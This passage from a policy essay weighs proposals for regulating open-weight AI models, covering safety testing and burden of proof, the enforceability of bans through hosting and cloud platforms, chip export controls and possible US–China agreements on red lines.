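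Better tests would make the argument less important. If researchers could sort 30 of the 38 safe models out of the inconclusive group without letting additional dangerous ones through, demanding proof of safety would block only 8 safe models along with the 5 dangerous ones. People on both sides therefore have a reason to pay for testing.

### Whether anyone can enforce a ban

A requirement to test a model has little force unless a bad result can stop its release. MacCarthy therefore wants governments to ban open models that fail. Tony Peng, an AI reporter MacCarthy quotes, thinks a ban would be useless because people share published weights around the world within minutes. In Peng's view, law-abiding American companies would lose access to the models while criminals elsewhere kept downloading them.

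MacCarthy compares this with the claim that if guns are outlawed, only outlaws will have guns. He argues that governments ban guns anyway, and that public safety improves greatly. They also ban child pornography and copyright infringement, although some people break those laws. Most people who want a model's weights get them from a platform such as Hugging Face or run them on servers rented from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and American law applies to all of these companies. A ban would drive a dangerous model underground, where ordinary companies and users would be as reluctant to look for it as they are to buy stolen credit cards.

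He is right that an imperfect ban can reduce harm. His argument is strongest for very large models like Kimi K3 and weakest for small ones that run on a laptop. Even with large models, a general cloud company would have to inspect the machines its customers rent to enforce the ban, including machines that hospitals rent to keep patient records private. Hosting platforms could enforce it more easily because they can recognise an exact copy of a banned file, but retraining the model produces a different file.

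How much an imperfect ban achieves also depends on the harm. Suppose 1,000 people would misuse a certain model and a ban stops 950 of them. If the harm is fraud and each would have stolen about the same amount, the ban prevents 95 per cent of the losses. If the harm is a pandemic and each of them who gets the model has an independent 1 per cent chance of starting one, a pandemic is almost certain without the ban and still about 39 per cent likely (1 − 0.99⁵⁰) with it. The ban is well worth having in both cases, but it comes close to solving the problem only in the case of fraud. For the gravest dangers, a rule has to work before the model is first published, when it needs to bind only the developer.

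Amodei objected to a different ban, which some American officials had considered and which would have forbidden US businesses to use Chinese open models. He said it would do nothing about misuse, because the people who plan attacks are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. MacCarthy's ban would apply to models that had failed a test, wherever they came from, and would also bind the platforms that distribute them. His ban is harder to call protectionist and would put more obstacles in an attacker's way.

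### Developers beyond the reach of the law

MacCarthy concedes that his ban can't easily reach facilities, developers and customers outside the United States. This is a large concession because, according to *Red Lines* (2026), at least seven Chinese developers now produce highly capable systems and release them with open weights. The EU's law covers foreign developers that put a model on the European market, but a company with no office or income in Europe has little to fear from a European fine.

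Anthropic favours restricting what developers beyond the reach of American law need to train a strong model. Amodei wants to stop sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, pursue smugglers and deter large-scale distillation. He argues that China can't overtake the United States without American chips, and that these measures would lead to fewer strong models from developers American law can't reach. The restrictions apply before a model is trained, so they avoid the main weakness of a ban on weights, which is that copies already released can't be recovered.

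But export controls assign no burden of proof about any particular model. They hold back a Chinese medical model as much as a Chinese hacking model, and a developer can't escape them by passing a safety test. The law firm Mishcon de Reya objects that Anthropic itself sells to the American government and defence customers, so Anthropic's complaint is about which state has the capability. The firm accepts that this may be sound American policy but doesn't consider it an argument about safety. Amodei's priorities partly support this reading, since his main worry is that authoritarian states will gain military superiority, with or without open weights, and his second is the misuse of published models.

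The alternative is to persuade other governments to adopt similar tests. Amodei admits that testing would need to be global and include even the Chinese Communist Party. He thinks limited cooperation against biological weapons may be possible because it is in China's interest too. MacCarthy points out that American and Chinese police already work together against child pornography networks and online scam centres. He would require any model sold or offered in the United States to pass American safety reviews. He would then use access to that market as leverage in talks with China that were due to begin in September. He argues that Washington gives up this leverage by exempting open models.

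There is real leverage over companies that earn money from American customers through an API, but less over one that only gives its weights away. Chinese police also have their own reasons to pursue scam centres, whereas strict limits on open weights would hurt China more than the United States, because Chinese companies lead in open models. An agreement is most plausible where a release would badly harm both countries' interests. A shared red line for help with pandemic pathogens fits this better than one for hacking, because both governments also want to be able to hack.
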